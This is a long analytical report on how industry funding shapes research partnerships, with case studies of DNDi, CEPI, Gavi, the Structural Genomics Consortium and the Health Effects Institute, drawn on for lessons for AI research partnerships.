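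The foundation's supporters could reply that about a billion people smoke, many of them find it hard to quit, and a tobacco company ought to help pay for solutions. The foundation's written rules could not settle this dispute, because they covered only decisions made after its mission and its sole major funder were already set. A cap on any one funder's share would have ruled out this arrangement. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, by contrast takes money from both vehicle makers and the American government.

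The company made a final payment of $122.5 million in 2023 and ended the agreement. The foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and no longer accepts tobacco industry funding. After the final payment, the company could no longer threaten to withdraw its funding, but the organisation's existing funds still came from tobacco money.

### Company money in AI research

Studies of AI research have more often measured who funds it and who gets cited than whether results favour the funder. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with data up to 2022, and identified funders from the acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

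| Funding | Papers | Median citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 570 |
| Public bodies and non-profits | 25,190 | 44 | 893 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 380 |

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers had at least 570 citations each. This calculation favours small groups. If a group doubled in size by adding papers with the same citation counts, its index would less than double, so its percentage would fall. Median citations are a fairer comparison, and the median for company-funded papers was about twice that for papers with public or non-profit funding.

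Gnewuch and Ruas also describe company-funded research as insular, because company-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than average. But in their data, researchers with other funding, and those with none, favour their own group even more. Subject matter also differed little, with the ten most-cited fields receiving 77% of citations in company-funded papers and 75% in papers with public or non-profit funding.

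These figures leave out much of what AI companies contribute. Authors may not acknowledge free computing time, data or access to models, and the dataset ends before the industry's recent growth. Citation counts also cannot show whether anyone avoided a topic. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier work that is more relevant to a partnership that audits AI. In that work, 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

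*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues from examples rather than systematic measurement. Most of the examples come from social media, where companies control the data that independent researchers need. In one project on the 2020 American election, academics could choose their own team, but Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". During the study, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not disclose when they first published.

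In a newer project, Meta will give four laboratories data on teenagers' use of its platforms, but the researchers may not ask what content the teenagers saw. They can therefore study how long a teenager spent on the platform but not whether posts about eating disorders did harm. In effect, Meta has earmarked its in-kind contribution. An AI company would have similar control over which questions a partnership could answer if it gave access to its model but not to its usage records.

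Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged funding from the company. The gap suggests that disclosure is incomplete, but it is only a rough measure because it compares people with papers, and some recipients may not have published anything from the money.

### Companies may choose researchers who already agree

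A sponsored researcher may produce findings the company likes without being influenced by it. Companies can fund scientists whose views or methods already suit them and then leave those scientists alone, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection."

Suppose 100 scientists study a product, and each publishes one paper a year. Half use methods that tend to find harm, and half use methods that tend not to. The company funds 20 scientists from the second half, which lets each publish three papers a year. The 100 scientists now publish 140 papers a year, and the share that finds no harm rises from 50% to 64%. All the company-funded papers find no harm, compared with 38% of the rest. A reviewer would see a strong link between funding and results, even though no scientist had changed their mind.

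According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The funding helped many of these scientists become leaders in the field, where they could influence which methods their colleagues used. Selective funding can therefore eventually affect scientists who never took company money.

Interviews suggest that selection and influence can follow one another. *The 'snowball effect'* (Mitchell and McCambridge, 2021) reports interviews with seven alcohol researchers who had received industry money early in their careers. Most had applied for it themselves, often because a supervisor or colleague had done so, and all said the funders had not interfered with their work. Five later accepted invitations to advise industry bodies, and some received further grants without an open competition.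 One recalled that a career without the first grant "would have looked very different". The sample is tiny, and people may not notice what influences them, but these accounts show how money with no conditions can still build a lasting relationship.

The Cochrane review compares studies rather than the same scientists over time, so it cannot show whether companies select scientists whose work already suits them or influence the work they fund. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the same scientists' work before and after they received company money. A stronger test would be for a funder to choose by lottery among equally good applicants.

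If companies influence researchers by threatening to withdraw support, an AI partnership can protect the researchers with fixed terms, rights to keep the data and freedom to publish. An AI data commons could write the same protections into its gift agreements. These clauses don't prevent companies from selecting researchers who already want to do work the companies like. To address selection, the partnership can let people the companies did not appoint choose who receives the money, and make sure they fund researchers whose methods are likely to find problems as well as those whose methods are not.

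## Three health partnerships under pressure: DNDi, CEPI and Gavi

The protections in a contract last only as long as the partnership insists on them. The case studies of DNDi, CEPI and Gavi can test whether partnerships do. Each covers what the rule was, who objected, what happened next, and whether the partnership kept to its mission.

The three partnerships deal with drug companies in different ways. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) has no serving company employees on its board. CEPI relies on companies to develop the vaccines it pays for. Gavi buys vaccines from companies whose representatives hold two of its 28 board seats.

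DNDi is well known for its independence, and CEPI and Gavi had disputes that left a public record. Partnerships where self-censorship prevented any dispute are missing. Three cases cannot show how often a rule works, and these partnerships also differ in their diseases, funders and tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one rule. But a single case can refute a general claim, such as that company board members always ruin a mission. It can also show whether a rule changed before or after a company complained.

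### DNDi: strict rules and little to capture

DNDi develops treatments for diseases such as sleeping sickness and Chagas disease, whose patients are mostly too poor to interest drug companies. Its six founding partners are the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the Institut Pasteur in France, Malaysia's health ministry, and public research bodies in Brazil, India and Kenya. Each nominates one board member. Another member represents patients, and the board may appoint up to eight more for their skills. Members serve four-year terms, up to three in a row, and the board elects new members.

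None of the 13 board members DNDi lists currently works for a drug company. The closest is the board's secretary, Paul Herrling, formerly of Novartis. This seems to be a habit rather than a rule, since DNDi's terms of reference for board members do not bar company employees and include drug research among the kinds of expertise the board looks for. Funders have closer ties to the board. MSF has given DNDi both money and a board member, and another member works at the public health institute of Norway, whose government is a donor.

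A separate Scientific Advisory Committee recommends projects, and the board decides which to approve. Most of the industry knowledge enters through this committee. Three of its 18 members have held senior posts at the drug company AbbVie, and a fourth founded and ran a drug discovery company. It is unclear from DNDi's list of members whether one of the AbbVie scientists, Dale Kempf, still works there. The board approves all the committee's members, so a company that disliked their advice could not recall them.

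DNDi's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023) requires board members, committee members and staff to declare salaries, shares, patents and sponsored travel when they join. The policy also covers their close relatives. At least two people review each declaration, and they can tell the person to leave the room, abstain from the decision or end the outside relationship. The policy aims to manage conflicts rather than avoid them all, which is sensible in a field with few experts. Its weakness is that insiders review the declarations. The declarations are also confidential, so an outsider cannot check whether a scientist with shares in a company left when the committee discussed its drug.

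DNDi lets no donor supply more than 25% of its budget, and it prefers unrestricted money, which it can move between projects. It raised €881.8 million from 2004 to 2024, an average of €42 million a year. At that level, the cap would limit each donor to about €10.5 million a year. Like any funder cap, DNDi's does not limit the combined share of several governments with the same interests, and it does not reduce dependence on a company that owns a promising compound.

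DNDi has delivered fourteen treatments for six diseases. Some are new combinations or formulations of existing drugs, so it has invented fewer than fourteen new drugs. But the treatments are for the patients its founders had in mind, and DNDi has had no public dispute over its rules as large as CEPI's.

Another possible explanation for this record is that companies had little reason to capture DNDi, because most of the diseases it works on have no market. If so, DNDi would have stayed on its mission even with weaker rules.

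Two facts count against this explanation, though neither settles the matter. First, work on neglected diseases can have commercial value. The Center for Transformational Health Law's *Equitable Access Review* (2025) explains that American regulators give developers of some treatments for neglected diseases a voucher, which they can sell, for faster review of another drug. Vouchers have often sold for around $100 million, more than twice DNDi's average annual income. A company could have a reason to steer a partnership towards diseases that qualify.

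Second, DNDi has worked on hepatitis C, a disease with a very profitable market. Gilead launched its drug sofosbuvir in the United States at $84,000 a course. DNDi worked with the Egyptian manufacturer Pharco and the Malaysian government to develop another drug, ravidasvir, for use alongside cheap versions of sofosbuvir. Malaysia registered ravidasvir in 2021. The project offered poorer countries an alternative to companies' high-priced treatments.

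However, Gilead was not one of DNDi's main funders, which were governments, foundations and MSF, and none of them had a hepatitis C drug to protect. DNDi has probably never had to enforce its rules against a major funder with a lot to lose, as an AI partnership would if it audited its funders' models. DNDi's record shows that a partnership can produce treatments without company board members or large single donors, but not how well the same rules would hold if the funders were competitors.

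### CEPI's first access policy and its replacement

CEPI was more exposed than DNDi because it needed things that only companies could supply. Governments and foundations launched it in January 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to pay for vaccines against diseases such as Lassa fever. Most of the money was public or charitable, but drug companies had much of the expertise and most of the factories. The dispute that followed was about CEPI's payment terms and did not affect its choice of diseases. It is still relevant to agenda capture because it shows what happened to a written commitment when companies objected to it and CEPI could not easily replace them.

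CEPI's interim board approved a detailed access policy in February 2017. The interim chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, described the plan to Anderson (*Public-Private Coalition's High-Profile Delinkage Policy For Emerging Vaccines*, 2017). CEPI did not want to own patents, which are expensive to maintain, but it would attach conditions to their use. Where it was the only funder, or shared the cost with like-minded public funders, it would keep prices close to the cost of production. It could do this by having several manufacturers compete or by contracting with one that agreed to such a price. Where it was one of many funders, it would issue licences that required lower prices for poorer countries.

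Vaccine makers had three objections, according to ACTION's *Equitable Access and Product Development Partnerships* (2024). They feared losing control of intellectual property they had developed, or planned to use, for other products. They disliked a "step-in" clause that would let CEPI take over a project, transfer it to a competitor or share results the company wanted to keep private. They also argued that CEPI setting a price on its own would be a dangerous precedent.

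The first objection has some merit. A company may use one technology both for a Lassa vaccine that will never make money and for a vaccine that earns billions in rich countries. If CEPI's conditions on the Lassa vaccine gave a rival access to the shared technology, the company could lose far more than CEPI was paying it.

Some civil society groups and academics thought the same policy was too weak. They wanted the vaccines to be in the public domain because public money was paying for them, and they complained that CEPI had consulted them only after writing the policy.

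The interim board had asked for a review after one year, and in December 2018 the board adopted a much shorter policy, cut from 13 pages to three according to ACTION. The table compares the two versions with CEPI's later practice. The table's information on price clauses draws on Røttingen's account and an advocacy page, *Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*.

| Subject | Policy of February 2017 | Policy of December 2018 | Later practice |
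|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | CEPI sets limits on the price, with firm requirements for poorer countries | CEPI works with other health bodies towards a price that allows access and is sustainable for the manufacturer | CEPI negotiates a price formula in each contract and increasingly seeks a cap |
| Intellectual property | Developers keep their patents, but CEPI sets conditions and can step in | Few specific terms | Many contracts include a licence that lets CEPI step in, which large companies resist |
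| Publication of agreements | CEPI publishes a summary of each agreement, with rare exceptions | Staff summarise agreements for the board | CEPI publishes summaries of access terms but not full contracts |
| Board approval | The board must approve any decision not to publish a summary | No such requirement | A board committee reviews funding agreements |

Ravelo (2019) reported in *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* that CEPI weakened its publication rule in two steps. The 2017 policy promised a public summary of every agreement "unless there is an exceptional reason not to", and the board had to approve each exception. A draft in October 2018 removed the need for board approval. The version the board adopted in December mentioned only summaries that would help the board oversee the agreements, so anyone who wanted a summary made public had to persuade the staff.

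MSF had helped write the first policy, and its international president, Joanne Liu, sat on CEPI's board until October 2018. In MSF's *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019), Liu and Els Torreele called the new policy "vague, toothless and weak". They accused the board of giving in to industry and never applying the first policy to the contracts it was meant to govern.

In a reply reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Exchange of letters between MSF and CEPI* (2019), CEPI said that specific access requirements had been a barrier to many potential partners and that the access terms in its contracts are legally binding. In *You can't beat epidemics without equitable access to vaccines*, CEPI's chief executive, Hatchett, added that the revised policy kept several approaches from the first one and had allowed CEPI to try others. Both sides therefore agreed that companies'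 reluctance had contributed to the revision, but they disagreed about whether the change was worth making.

The best argument for CEPI is that strict access terms do nothing for patients if nobody develops the vaccine, but there is little evidence that its first policy had this effect. In its reply, CEPI did not name any of the partners it had lost. It committed up to $350 million in the year to March 2019, and by then it was funding 21 vaccines. The board did not replace the first policy until about nine months into that year, so the policy did not stop CEPI from finding partners. But if MSF was right that CEPI had not applied the policy, these contracts cannot show whether companies would have accepted its terms.

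The timing also does not prove that CEPI gave in, because the interim board had ordered the review in advance. In *Finding equipoise* (Huneycutt, Lurie and colleagues, 2020), CEPI's chief executive and colleagues describe the policy as one they expected to keep revising. Scheduling a review in advance is good practice, but it also gives objectors a date to aim for. A partnership could reduce this risk by requiring a larger majority to weaken a commitment than to strengthen it.

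CEPI had no such requirement, and only seven voting members, out of a full board of 12, were present when the board voted in December. Liu had left, and no civil society representative had filled the seat. A vaccine executive from Takeda chaired the committee responsible for finding new members, although a CEPI spokesperson pointed out that four others shared the work, including people from the Gates Foundation and the German government. CEPI had sent the draft to all members for comment in November. One of the absent members, the Indian vaccine scientist Gagandeep Kang, later defended the new policy and said the board had discussed it extensively. Better attendance might not have changed the result, but it would have made the decision harder to criticize.

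### What CEPI obtained during COVID-19

The pandemic tested the flexible policy a year later. CEPI (2022) commissioned an external review from Georgetown University's Center for Transformational Health Law, which covers 28 agreements with 17 partners. CEPI paid many developers in two stages. Step 1 money came quickly, with only a broad expectation that access terms would follow. The larger Step 2 payments came with detailed commitments, joint monitoring groups and a licence that let CEPI step in.

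This arrangement let work start within weeks, but it postponed the hardest negotiation until a successful company would have more choices. Moderna signed a Step 1 agreement on 23 January 2020 and does not appear in the review's list of Step 2 agreements. CEPI's contribution to Moderna was tiny compared with the billions the American government later committed, so stricter terms might have led the company to refuse the money. Some people interviewed for the review thought CEPI could still have demanded modest concessions at Step 1, while others thought any promising vaccine deserved quick support, whatever the terms.

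CEPI obtained its best access terms from universities and from smaller and newer companies, as resource dependence theory would predict, since those partners had fewer other sources of money. This is less reassuring for patients, because the partners with the least bargaining power were not always the first to produce a vaccine. By April 2022, only one of the vaccines with Step 2 agreements had the WHO emergency listing it needed for distribution through COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines. ACTION quotes a separate 2022 evaluation, which found that a few CEPI-funded vaccines did not match WHO's profile for poorer countries and came too late for the acute phase of the pandemic.

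CEPI's greatest success was the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which it supported early. By November 2021, manufacturers had supplied two billion doses, about two-thirds of them to low-income and lower-middle-income countries. COVAX had delivered more than 175 million of these doses, about 9% of the total, so most were supplied through other arrangements. Oxford's and AstraZeneca's decisions about price and manufacturing partners also mattered, and the review cannot separate their effect from that of CEPI's contract.

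Some of the contracts included CEPI's commitment to access "regardless of ability to pay", while others required prices to be "commercially sustainable" or promised that the partner would not lose money in any market. These terms can conflict when a country cannot afford the cost of production. The reviewers recommended that CEPI reconsider the policy's language. CEPI replied that it needed flexibility and that each contract's terms depended partly on the "relative leverage of the negotiating parties".

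The review praised CEPI's commitment to access, but it relied on ten interviews that CEPI's staff arranged with nine people, all of them CEPI staff or members of its Equitable Access Committee. The reviewers also read the confidential contracts, so their comparison of the clauses is more reliable than their judgement of how CEPI behaved in negotiations. In *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives* (Ravelo, 2022), Francisco Viegas of MSF said the review would have been unnecessary if the contracts had been public.

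### The access policy now in force

CEPI still bases its contracts on principles rather than the fixed rules of 2017, but it has rebuilt some of the old safeguards inside the organisation. In March 2020, MSF noted that the policy had not changed, but it was "cautiously optimistic" because a new board committee was reviewing every funding agreement. MSF had proposed something similar during the 2018 revision, though it had wanted a committee of independent experts. Its public criticism did not restore the 2017 policy but may have helped to produce the committee.

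CEPI's *Equitable Access Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) require the committee to include at least four board members and allow the board to add outside experts as voting members. The committee leads revisions of the access policy and can act for the board on some matters. CEPI must publish a summary of each meeting. In 2022, the reviewers recommended that CEPI consider adding a civil society representative or another member from a poorer country. The head of the African health charity Amref joined the full board that year, but the new terms do not guarantee either addition.

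The terms CEPI seeks are also more specific than the policy itself. According to CEPI's *Equitable Access Framework* (2023), it increasingly asks companies to cap prices for poorer countries at the cost of production plus a fixed percentage. Where it can, it also obtains the right to audit that cost. Without an audit, a company could raise its cap by overstating its cost. For example, if a dose cost $2 to make and the contract allowed a 20% margin, the cap should be $2.40, but a company that reported a cost of $3 could charge $3.60.

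Step-in rights are harder to get, because multinational companies and developers of vaccine platforms, the technologies that can produce many vaccines, resist them for strategic reasons. CEPI now also uses a weaker tool, the first right to fund further development. This helps if a project runs out of money, but not if a company that can fund the work itself decides to sell to richer countries first. CEPI's experience supports the rival explanation for DNDi's calm record, because companies resisted most where the technology was worth most to them. AI models are similar to vaccine platforms, since a company uses the same model for many products, so AI companies may accept strict conditions on a dataset but refuse them on a model.

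In 2024, CEPI commissioned a review of its agreements on vaccines against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease (O'Neill Institute, 2025). The reviewers, from the same Georgetown centre as in 2022, found that the terms for emergency stocks and for sharing revenue from rich countries fitted the access policy well. This suggests that detailed terms can survive under a general policy. But the policy is broad enough that a contract can comply with it fairly easily, so compliance is weaker evidence than it would have been under the 2017 rules.

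Outsiders still cannot check the agreements for themselves. CEPI's *Transparency and Confidentiality Policy* (2023) exempts information partners provide with a "reasonable expectation of confidentiality", so a company can often keep a clause secret by treating it as confidential from the start. CEPI says it has no right to publish full agreements without its partners' consent, but it gives its board and investors summaries, and they can ask to see the agreements. In December 2023, activist groups asked CEPI to publish its pricing terms (Green, 2023, *Vaccine org CEPI under pressure to share pricing agreements*). Public Citizen's *Letter to CEPI* argues that the public interest in the access terms outweighs the companies' interest in confidentiality, especially since public investors supply most of the money.

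The number of documents a partnership publishes is a poor guide to its commitments. In May 2024, ACTION scored partnerships on the access information on their websites and gave CEPI ten points and DNDi seven. PATH, a large health non-profit, scored 17, mostly for its many online case studies, although ACTION noted that it lacked clear access policies. DNDi does better on the documents most useful for checking a promise, because it publishes its template contracts and intellectual property policy. CEPI has also published a template agreement, but readers cannot tell from a template which clauses a large company removed.

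CEPI's framework suggests that if governments and universities all attached access conditions to their research money, companies would find it harder to avoid those conditions by choosing another funder. DNDi's *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) covers how governments could do this under the agreement, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2025. Until such conditions are common, a partnership with strict rules has to compete with funders who ask for less.

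CEPI kept funding vaccines for epidemic diseases that companies had neglected, but it only partly kept its mission on access. It replaced a public commitment to access with private negotiation, in which the strongest companies could get the best terms. The later committee and price caps restored some protection, but they depend on people inside CEPI to enforce them.

### Gavi's purchases of pneumococcal vaccine

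At Gavi, vaccine makers sit on the board that spends money on their products. The largest dispute concerned vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies had developed these vaccines for rich countries but had little reason to build factories to supply poor ones, because once a factory existed, a large buyer could push the price down until it barely covered running costs.

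An advance market commitment addresses this problem by having donors promise money before the factories exist. Gavi and its donors launched one in 2009, for which Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Participating companies agreed to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. They also received a $3.50 subsidy per dose on roughly the first fifth of their doses, bringing the price of those doses to $7.

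A company's share of the subsidy depended on its share of an annual target of 200 million doses. In 2010, Pfizer and GSK each signed up to supply 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, which entitled each to $225 million. Over ten years, that meant 300 million doses each:

- At $3.50 a dose, the doses would cost $1,050 million.
- With the subsidy of $225 million, the total would be $1,275 million.
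- The average price would therefore be $4.25 a dose, or $12.75 for a child who received three doses.

Gavi requires board members to declare their interests and stay out of decisions in which they have a conflict. Its minutes record company representatives recusing themselves from decisions on vaccines. The company representatives on the board also had limited control over the scheme's design. An expert committee chose pneumococcus from six candidate diseases in 2006. The donors, the World Bank and Gavi then settled the terms with advice from outside economists, after consulting the industry. The board's main role was to commit Gavi's own money for the doses and approve support for individual countries.

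Recusal is a narrow safeguard because it applies only to particular decisions. A company representative who leaves the room for a vote on pneumococcal vaccine can return for a discussion of how much Gavi should spend on new vaccines in general, or how hard it should bargain over price. Those discussions can affect the company's income just as much. Recusal also does not cover the earlier consultation with industry on the scheme's design.

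MSF was the most persistent critic. It argued that Pfizer and GSK had already developed their vaccines for profitable markets and did not need such a large subsidy, and called for a price of $5 per child. The companies did not publish their production costs, so outsiders could not tell how generous the terms were. According to CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines*, MSF's seven-year campaign led to lower prices for developing countries. The campaign's effect is hard to separate from the effects of larger orders and the approach of a new competitor.

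That competitor was the Serum Institute of India, whose vaccine gained WHO approval in December 2019 and cost Gavi $2 a dose. At that price, the 300 million doses in the example would have cost $600 million instead of $1,275 million. The comparison is unfair to the original scheme, because the cheaper vaccine did not exist in 2010 and children would have had to wait for it, but it shows how much a second type of supplier was worth. By late 2019, MSF was objecting that Pfizer and GSK had received about $1.2 billion of the $1.5 billion, and it urged Gavi to keep the rest for newer manufacturers. The scheme had rewarded the first companies able to sign up, which were the two already selling the vaccine.

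Evaluations that favour the scheme focus on how many children it reached. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, three economists who had worked on its design, reported in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccine, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. They calculated that 67 million fewer infants would have received it if it had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought without such a commitment. This comparison is weak, however, because it uses only one other vaccine, which had its own supply problems. The economists also accepted that the companies were already close to a product in 2009, so the scheme did more to expand production than to encourage research.

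Gavi kept its mission in the sense that matters most, because children in poor countries received a vaccine that had previously taken many years to reach them. But it may have paid too much, which would have left less for other vaccines. This suggests that company influence is hardest to detect in the terms on which a partnership pursues its goal, since a supplier can benefit from those terms without changing the goal. An AI partnership that buys computing time from one of its funders would therefore need to compare the funder's price with other offers, as well as check that its projects fit the mission.

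### The Global Fund and Heineken

Outside critics can sometimes stop a partnership with a company even when they have no vote. In January 2018, the Global Fund announced that the brewer Heineken would contribute logistics expertise in kind to help deliver health supplies in Africa, where its beer reaches many places that medicines do not. Public health and alcohol policy groups objected that drinking increases the risk of tuberculosis and HIV infection, two of the three diseases the Fund fights, and that the partnership would improve Heineken's reputation and its access to governments.

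The Global Fund suspended the partnership at the end of March, about two months after announcing it. It cited reports that Heineken's female beer promoters in Africa faced sexual exploitation and health risks, which was not the reason the health groups had emphasised. The critics got the result they wanted, but the Fund did not concede that a brewer's business conflicted with its mission. A rule excluding companies whose products worsen the diseases a partnership fights would have prevented the deal.

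The Fund lost little by suspending the partnership, because it spends billions of dollars a year and could deliver medicines without Heineken. MSF had less success at CEPI, which believed it could not do its work without the companies that disliked its policy. Public pressure is therefore most likely to succeed against a minor corporate partner. An AI partnership could probably drop a conference sponsor after a few critical letters, but would find it much harder to drop the company that supplies most of its computing time.

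## Shared science with industry money: three institutions

DNDi, CEPI and Gavi deal in medicines that somebody has to make and sell, so what companies could gain or lose depended largely on patents, prices and orders. These matter less when a partnership gives its results away. The Structural Genomics Consortium studies the shapes of proteins, the Health Effects Institute studies air pollution, and GISAID is a database of virus sequences. All three produce or hold knowledge that people can use without paying, and they are the closest health precedents for an open AI dataset.

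A partnership can make all its results open for anyone to use and still lack independence if its funders choose its projects. Suppose a laboratory studies 100 proteins a year and its funders, who all sell cancer drugs, pick 90 of them for their links to cancer. A scientist working on sleeping sickness may download all 100 results, but at most ten are likely to help.

### The Structural Genomics Consortium: free results from a funders' list

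Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists can design them more easily if they know its three-dimensional shape. The Structural Genomics Consortium began in 2003 to work out these shapes and publish them. Under its *Open Science Policy*, public and private funders become "Members", scientists at host universities do the research, and the results go into the public domain. According to Ontario Genomics' *Structural Genomics Consortium*, eight drug companies help cover the cost.

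The consortium files no patents, so a funder cannot charge its rivals for using a structure or stop them from using it. In one project, GlaxoSmithKline researchers advised the consortium on a compound that killed cancer cells. The consortium gave the compound away, and according to University of Toronto Magazine, more than 25 companies went on to work with it. A company can still patent a drug it designs with the help of a free structure.

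Funders had much more control over which proteins the consortium studied. It had to solve the structures of 350 human proteins by mid-2007, all from a list the funders provided, and it solved 465. Its chief executive, Aled Edwards, told SciBX, a journal on the business of biomedical science, that the consortium had started with two people, empty laboratories and $100 million. For the next period it promised 650 structures, including some hard-to-study proteins that sit in cell membranes, and it had solved 692 by 2011.

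These numbers show that the consortium was productive, but not that the list contained the right proteins. A target measured in structures also gives staff a reason to start with the easiest proteins on the list. The promise to include membrane proteins reduced this problem.

Paying members of the Structural Genomics Consortium have other ways to influence its work. According to UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships*, they may nominate proteins, propose people for committees and the board, join projects to make research compounds, and send their own scientists to work in the consortium's laboratories. The consortium explained why in slides from 2010, where it advised other partnerships that their output must have value for every participant, including results that fit companies' "internal interests".

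Members of the public can nominate proteins too. The Structural Genomics Consortium ranks their suggestions by the strength of the link to a disease, the plausibility of a treatment, the need for research tools and the prospects for collaboration. The University of Oxford, which handles the nomination form, reserves the right to publish the nominated genes and statistics on the kinds of organisation that nominated them.

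It is unclear who outside the consortium could see the funders' own list. Companies would have good reason to keep it private, because rivals could use it to guess which drugs they were planning. But if the list is secret, outsiders cannot compare what companies asked for with what other scientists thought was neglected. A partnership could address both concerns by publishing the full list a few years later, without naming the companies that nominated each item.

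The companies' influence is not necessarily capture, because the consortium exists to speed up drug discovery. Lee (2015), in *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, argued from inside the consortium that sharing early research lowers the risk for everyone and brings more people into the work. When the consortium began, some academics complained instead that it was a factory that took money away from curiosity-driven science.

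The no-patent rule probably also affects which proteins companies nominate. A company that believes it is ahead of its rivals on a protein has little reason to nominate it, since everyone would receive the result. It is more likely to nominate proteins that interest it but that it would not pay to study alone. This would push the consortium towards less explored proteins, which may be a better use of public money, but companies' commercial plans would still have shaped the choice.

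The consortium commissioned an evaluation from the research institute RAND Europe and Canada's Institute on Governance. RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* set out to assess the open model's benefits for the partners and other researchers. Ontario Genomics credits the consortium's work with more than 25 clinical trials and many start-up companies. Some of those trials might have happened anyway, though probably later. Even if the consortium caused all of them, they would be evidence that people used its results, but not of what effect the funders' list had. Researchers could estimate that effect by comparing the proteins companies nominated with those the public nominated.

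### The Health Effects Institute: two sponsors who disagreed

Drug companies usually benefit when the consortium solves another structure, but carmakers that fund the Health Effects Institute (HEI) may face stricter rules for their products because of a study of exhaust fumes.

HEI grew out of a dispute between carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1977, Congress required the industry to show that its vehicles did not endanger public health, but the EPA doubted it could trust the industry's research. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) describes how an executive at the engine maker Cummins and an EPA official persuaded both sides to share the cost of an independent institute. It opened in 1980, and each side paid about $3 million a year.

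Daniel Greenbaum, then HEI's president, told Congress that the head of the EPA and the industry must both agree to each board member, and that no current employee of a sponsor may serve (Greenbaum (2012), in *Testimony of Daniel S. Greenbaum*). Either side can therefore reject a candidate it considers partisan. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. Once approved, the board appoints the scientific committees and oversees the staff without the sponsors.

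The board appoints separate committees to commission research and to review it. The Research Committee designs calls for proposals, runs the competitions and supervises the studies. When a study ends, the Review Committee, whose members had no part in it, examines the work and writes a commentary that HEI publishes with the full results. HEI's contracts also give it access to the underlying data. These rules make it hard for a sponsor to suppress a finding, and they prevent the scientists who chose a study from judging it.

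The sponsors have more say in the choice of topics. Guston and colleagues describe a cycle that begins when the Research Committee and staff ask sponsors what research they need. HEI still funds projects that address needs its public and private sponsors identified in its five-year plan, according to the federal grant record on HigherGov, a website that republishes such records. Outside scientists then assess the applications, the Research Committee selects the winners and the board gives final approval.

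### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known test came after Harvard researchers found higher death rates in American cities with more fine-particle pollution. The EPA relied on this work, known as the Six Cities study, and on a larger American Cancer Society study when it set air quality standards in 1997. Industry groups and some lawmakers questioned whether the results were reliable. HEI's board appointed an expert panel to oversee a reanalysis by a new team, which had to check confidential data without revealing participants' identities.

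In 2000, the reanalysis confirmed the original findings. HEI got about half its core funding from carmakers at the time, and its report strengthened the case for rules that industry groups had attacked. This is one of the clearest cases of a jointly funded body publishing a result that was unwelcome to some of its funders' allies, and probably to the funders.

But the case is better evidence that sponsors did not control the results than that they did not control the topics. Critics of the standards wanted the studies re-examined, though they did not get the answer they wanted. A study that a sponsor would rather nobody did would be a stronger sign of an independent agenda. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists an ongoing study of how zero-emission truck rules in Southern California affect pollution and health, although the sponsors include Cummins and Volvo's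 truck business. Another study, published in 2025, found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns. The EPA may have wanted both studies, in which case disagreement between sponsors kept them on the agenda.

HEI's independence also had a drawback. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that both the EPA and the 24 vehicle and engine makers then funding HEI considered its work credible and objective. But the EPA rated only "at least 44 percent" of it as highly relevant to current policy, and the report recommended more dialogue about research topics. In 1993, the National Academy of Sciences also judged the research high in quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness. It advised HEI to look for money outside the car industry, relax its insistence on balanced funding and improve its relations with sponsors, though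 closer relations are hard to reconcile with strict independence.

### HEI's money in 2025 and 2026

HEI still describes its core funding as joint and balanced, but its recent accounts show a less even split. The figures below are in millions of dollars, rounded, for years ending in June.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.4 | 5.1 |
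| Industry contributions | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Other income | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total income | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Spending | 15.2 | 15.7 |

The EPA supplied 56% of HEI's income in 2024–25, but most of the EPA's money came through energy contracts, which fund work on set subjects such as pollution near oil and gas wells. Excluding those contracts, industry's share of the two sponsors' money rose from 55% to 70% in a year. Industry's true share of the main programme's funding may be lower, because the American Petroleum Institute and ExxonMobil also support HEI, and some of the industry money may be for energy research.

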